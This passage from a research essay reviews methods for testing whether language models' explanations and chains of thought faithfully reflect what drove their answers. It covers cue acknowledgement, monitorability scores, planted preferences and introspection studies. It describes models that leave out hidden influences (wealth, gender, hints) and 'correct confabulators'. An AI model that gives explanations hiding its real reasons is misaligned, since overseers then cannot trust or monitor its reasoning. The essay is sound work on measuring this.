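$r$ is at its upper limit when as many of the credits as possible belong to answers that the cue caused, and at its lower limit when as few as possible do. If $p_1$ is 80%, $p_0$ is 20% and $T$ is 60%, then $R$ is 0.75 and $r$ is between 47% and 80%. More runs would give more precise estimates of $p_1$, $p_0$ and $T$ but wouldn't close the gap between the limits. The gap disappears if the model never gives the cued answer without the cue.

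The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. After one kind of training, Qwen3.5-4B's monitorability score on a set of logic questions rose by 12.45 points when Fu, Li and colleagues used the upper limit, but fell by 6.22 points when they used the lower one. Both limits cover only answers that the cue caused, so they can't replace the comparison with answers that the cue didn't cause.

### Choices to make before seeing the results

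Researchers have to decide when an explanation counts as crediting a cue. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that influenced it, whereas an earlier study had found 39%. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. In the fourth test, a broad definition raises the count in both groups, so it distorts the comparison less, provided that the judges don't know which group each explanation comes from.

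Automatic counts also need checking by hand. Eftekharizadeh read the 41 explanations from one model that a word-pattern detector had flagged as mentioning the expert, and found that only 35 did. The other six explanations were for questions about a specialist.

Several factors may have influenced an answer at once. In the earlier example where two experts both chose Mercury, removing one expert at a time will make both look irrelevant, and an explanation that truthfully cites them will look unfaithful. To find such cases, researchers need to test every combination of factors, which takes four prompts for two factors and 1,024 for ten.

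Testing many factors requires shortcuts. Matton and colleagues changed one concept at a time and assumed that each could change without affecting the others. To reduce the number of runs, they also assumed that concepts of the same type, such as demographic details, have effects of similar size across a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. This second assumption is reasonable for a consistent bias, but it could obscure the effect of a detail that matters in only one question.

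An explanation can pass the test for every factor on the list and still leave out one that nobody thought of. Matton and colleagues used a language model to list the concepts in each question, rather than testing only the biases they suspected, and so found the hidden influence of wealth on refusals. Siegel and colleagues describe a similar search across eight models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. It found unmentioned effects of gender, race and religion, which people might have expected, but also of Spanish fluency and a formal writing style.

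Edits should produce realistic questions, because strange wording can itself affect a model. Siegel and colleagues used a language model to rate how natural each inserted word sounded. They planned to keep the top 20%, but many of these still read badly, so they kept the top 5%. Their earlier paper lists other limits of this kind of edit. They inserted only single adjectives and adverbs, and didn't count a synonym of the inserted word as a mention.

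The controls and the rule for passing also have to be set before anyone sees the results. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three sets, one for building the tests, one for settling the remaining choices and one for a single final analysis. The rules, including the use of scrambled labels as a control, didn't change after that analysis. A failed test couldn't be replaced with a new one either, because anyone who keeps trying tests will eventually find one that passes. Several edits to one question aren't independent evidence, so Siegel and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, not individual edits.

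### Testing the tests

A careful procedure may still measure the wrong thing. The best way to check is to test it on models when researchers already know why those models answer as they do.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, separated faithful explanations from ones that only agree with the answer by giving models false beliefs. Suppose one copy of a model believes Berlin is the capital of France and another believes London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both should say no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" should be faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, though it supports the answer both copies give.

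A good measure of faithfulness should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Let $Z$ be a set of pairs, each with a faithful explanation $u$ and an unfaithful one $v$, and let $F$ be the measure. Its causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly:

$$D = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbf{1}\big[F(u) > F(v)\big].$$

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The four tasks were checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several facts. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

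| Measure | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Range over both models and all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc: compare Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.35–0.90 |
| Post-hoc: help an observer predict the answer | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01–0.08 |
| Post-hoc: insert a word and look for a mention | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chain of thought: compare Shapley values | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.32–0.94 |
| Chain of thought: cut it short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29–0.75 |
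| Chain of thought: replace it with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.27–0.82 |
| Chain of thought: add mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41–0.60 |
| Chain of thought: paraphrase it | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51–0.61 |

They conclude that no measure beats 0.5 across all models and tasks. Paraphrasing did score above 0.5 in all eight cases, but the difference was statistically significant in only five, and a measure that ranks 51% to 61% of pairs correctly is of little use for judging a single explanation. Replacing the chain of thought with dots was in one way worse, because on the same task it usually ranked the faithful explanation higher for one model and the unfaithful one higher for the other.

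The scores near zero are misleading because the formula counts a tie as a failure, and a pass-or-fail measure will often give both explanations the same result. A measure that always tied would score 0, but it would score 0.5 if each tie earned half a point. Zaman and Srivastava found that graded versions of the chain-of-thought measures scored much higher than pass-or-fail versions. For example, the score for the measure that replaces the text with dots rose from 0.008 to 0.824 for Qwen on fact-checking. Much of that gain could come from breaking ties.

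The test also depends on the model adopting the false beliefs. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava planted each belief by stating it in the prompt, then checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to the model than the other one. It nearly always was in fact-checking, but less than half the time in the analogy task, which makes the analogy scores hard to interpret. The most extreme Shapley scores, both high and low, come from that task. Even if a model accepts that Berlin is the capital of France, it may have answered "no" for some other reason.

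The study shows that a measure can seem sensible and still fail to recognise a faithful explanation. The study doesn't directly assess the fourth test, which scores a collection of explanations together instead of one at a time. To assess that test, researchers need whole models that they know to be faithful or unfaithful.

### Models with planted preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted known reasons by training. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Macbeth might care a lot about ceiling height and dislike natural light. An option with attribute values $x_i$, adjusted to a common scale, has the value

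$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

and the decision-maker chooses the option with the higher value. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without ever stating the weights. They then inferred the weights that each model used from 50 new choices per decision-maker and, in separate conversations, asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The correlations were:

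| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights with weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used with weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights used with reports by the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used with weights reported, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain the result in the second row, because the weights were random and the original models' reports hardly matched them. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their choices, because those choices weren't in the conversation. For the last row, the researchers trained each model to report the weights of half the decision-makers and tested it on the other half, so it couldn't have succeeded by memorising the reports.

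Still, the weights used and the weights reported may match because of a shared cause. Training on Macbeth's choices might teach a model to choose as he does and, separately, to describe his tastes:

$$\text{reported weights} \leftarrow \text{training on Macbeth's choices} \rightarrow \text{weights used}.$$

Training can be a common cause here because it differs from one decision-maker to the next. Two of the researchers, Morris and Plunkett, call this problem causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. A model trained to take risks might still call itself a risk-taker even if it somehow stopped taking them. They note that cues raise the same problem, since a model may mention a hint just because it is in the prompt. The only general solution they know is to change an internal state in a way that couldn't plausibly produce an accurate report except through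 that state. This solution is incomplete because it depends on a judgement of what is plausible.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside models trained the same way. They saved copies of Qwen3-32B while training it on choices. After 1,000 steps, the weights the model used correlated at 0.82 with the planted weights, but at only 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model on reports. The same training data had therefore produced an unfaithful model and, later, a faithful one that made similar choices.

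To compare them more closely, Atkinson and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to each copy and taught both copies the preferences of one new character. They repeated this with other characters and kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only one reported its preferences accurately. They then estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. The similarity between these two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the faithful models, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the unfaithful models, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

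An intervention supported this picture. The researchers ranked the added weights by their importance for one task, switched on only the top ones, and tested the model on the other task. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer of these weights than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect. In a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, training every layer didn't lead to accurate reports. But training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much more accurate, perhaps because the model could then access the stored preferences when describing them.

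This is good evidence that accurate reports can share a mechanism with the choices they describe. But all the faithful models came from the later copy and all the unfaithful ones from the earlier copy, so the extra training might explain some of the difference. The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can't reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model with accurate reports but low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which produces those reports through a process that doesn't involve its own decision.

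Researchers could try the fourth test on these models. Since the preferences follow a known formula, researchers can work out which attributes would have to change for a given choice to change. They could ask each model which attributes decided its choice, then compare how often it names attributes that mattered with how often it names ones that didn't. The ratio of the first rate to the second should be higher for the faithful model in most pairs. Ranking at least 22 of 32 pairs correctly would be better than chance at the usual 5% level. A test that fails with five attributes and a simple formula shouldn't be used to settle whether explanations of medical diagnoses are faithful, and one that succeeds may still fail on reasons that nobody planted in the model.

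### What a pass and a fail license

| Test | A pass supports | A fail supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Edit the explanation | The answer depends on the text, which may still omit what influenced it. | The answer doesn't depend on the edited part, or the model ignored or repaired the edit. |
| 2. Force another answer | The model uses something besides the answer placed in its reply, perhaps only its earlier messages. | The model can defend an answer it didn't choose. Explanations of its own answers may still be accurate. |
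| 3. Change the factor, answer fixed | The explanation depends on the factor or on its presence in the prompt. | Nobody has established that the explanation uses this factor. |
| 4. Compare cues | Crediting this cue is evidence that it mattered, on questions like those tested. | If the interval is narrow, crediting this cue says almost nothing about its influence. |
| 5. Information beyond the answer | The explanation contains something about this model that a substitute lacks. | An outsider's explanation would have been as useful, though the model's may still be accurate. |

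A failure on the fourth test supports a stronger conclusion than a search inside the network that finds nothing, because the search may have missed the route the influence took. The fourth test measures what a reader can learn from the explanations, whatever the route.

If a post-hoc explanation passes both the third and fourth tests, that is good evidence of a shared cause of the faithful kind. The third shows that the explanation doesn't depend on the answer alone, and the fourth shows that it doesn't merely repeat the prompt. A chain of thought must also pass the first test to support the claim that the answer depended on it. The results apply only to the factor that the researchers varied. For example, a model's explanations may reliably mention the influence of expert opinion but never mention that the model also favours the first option on the list.
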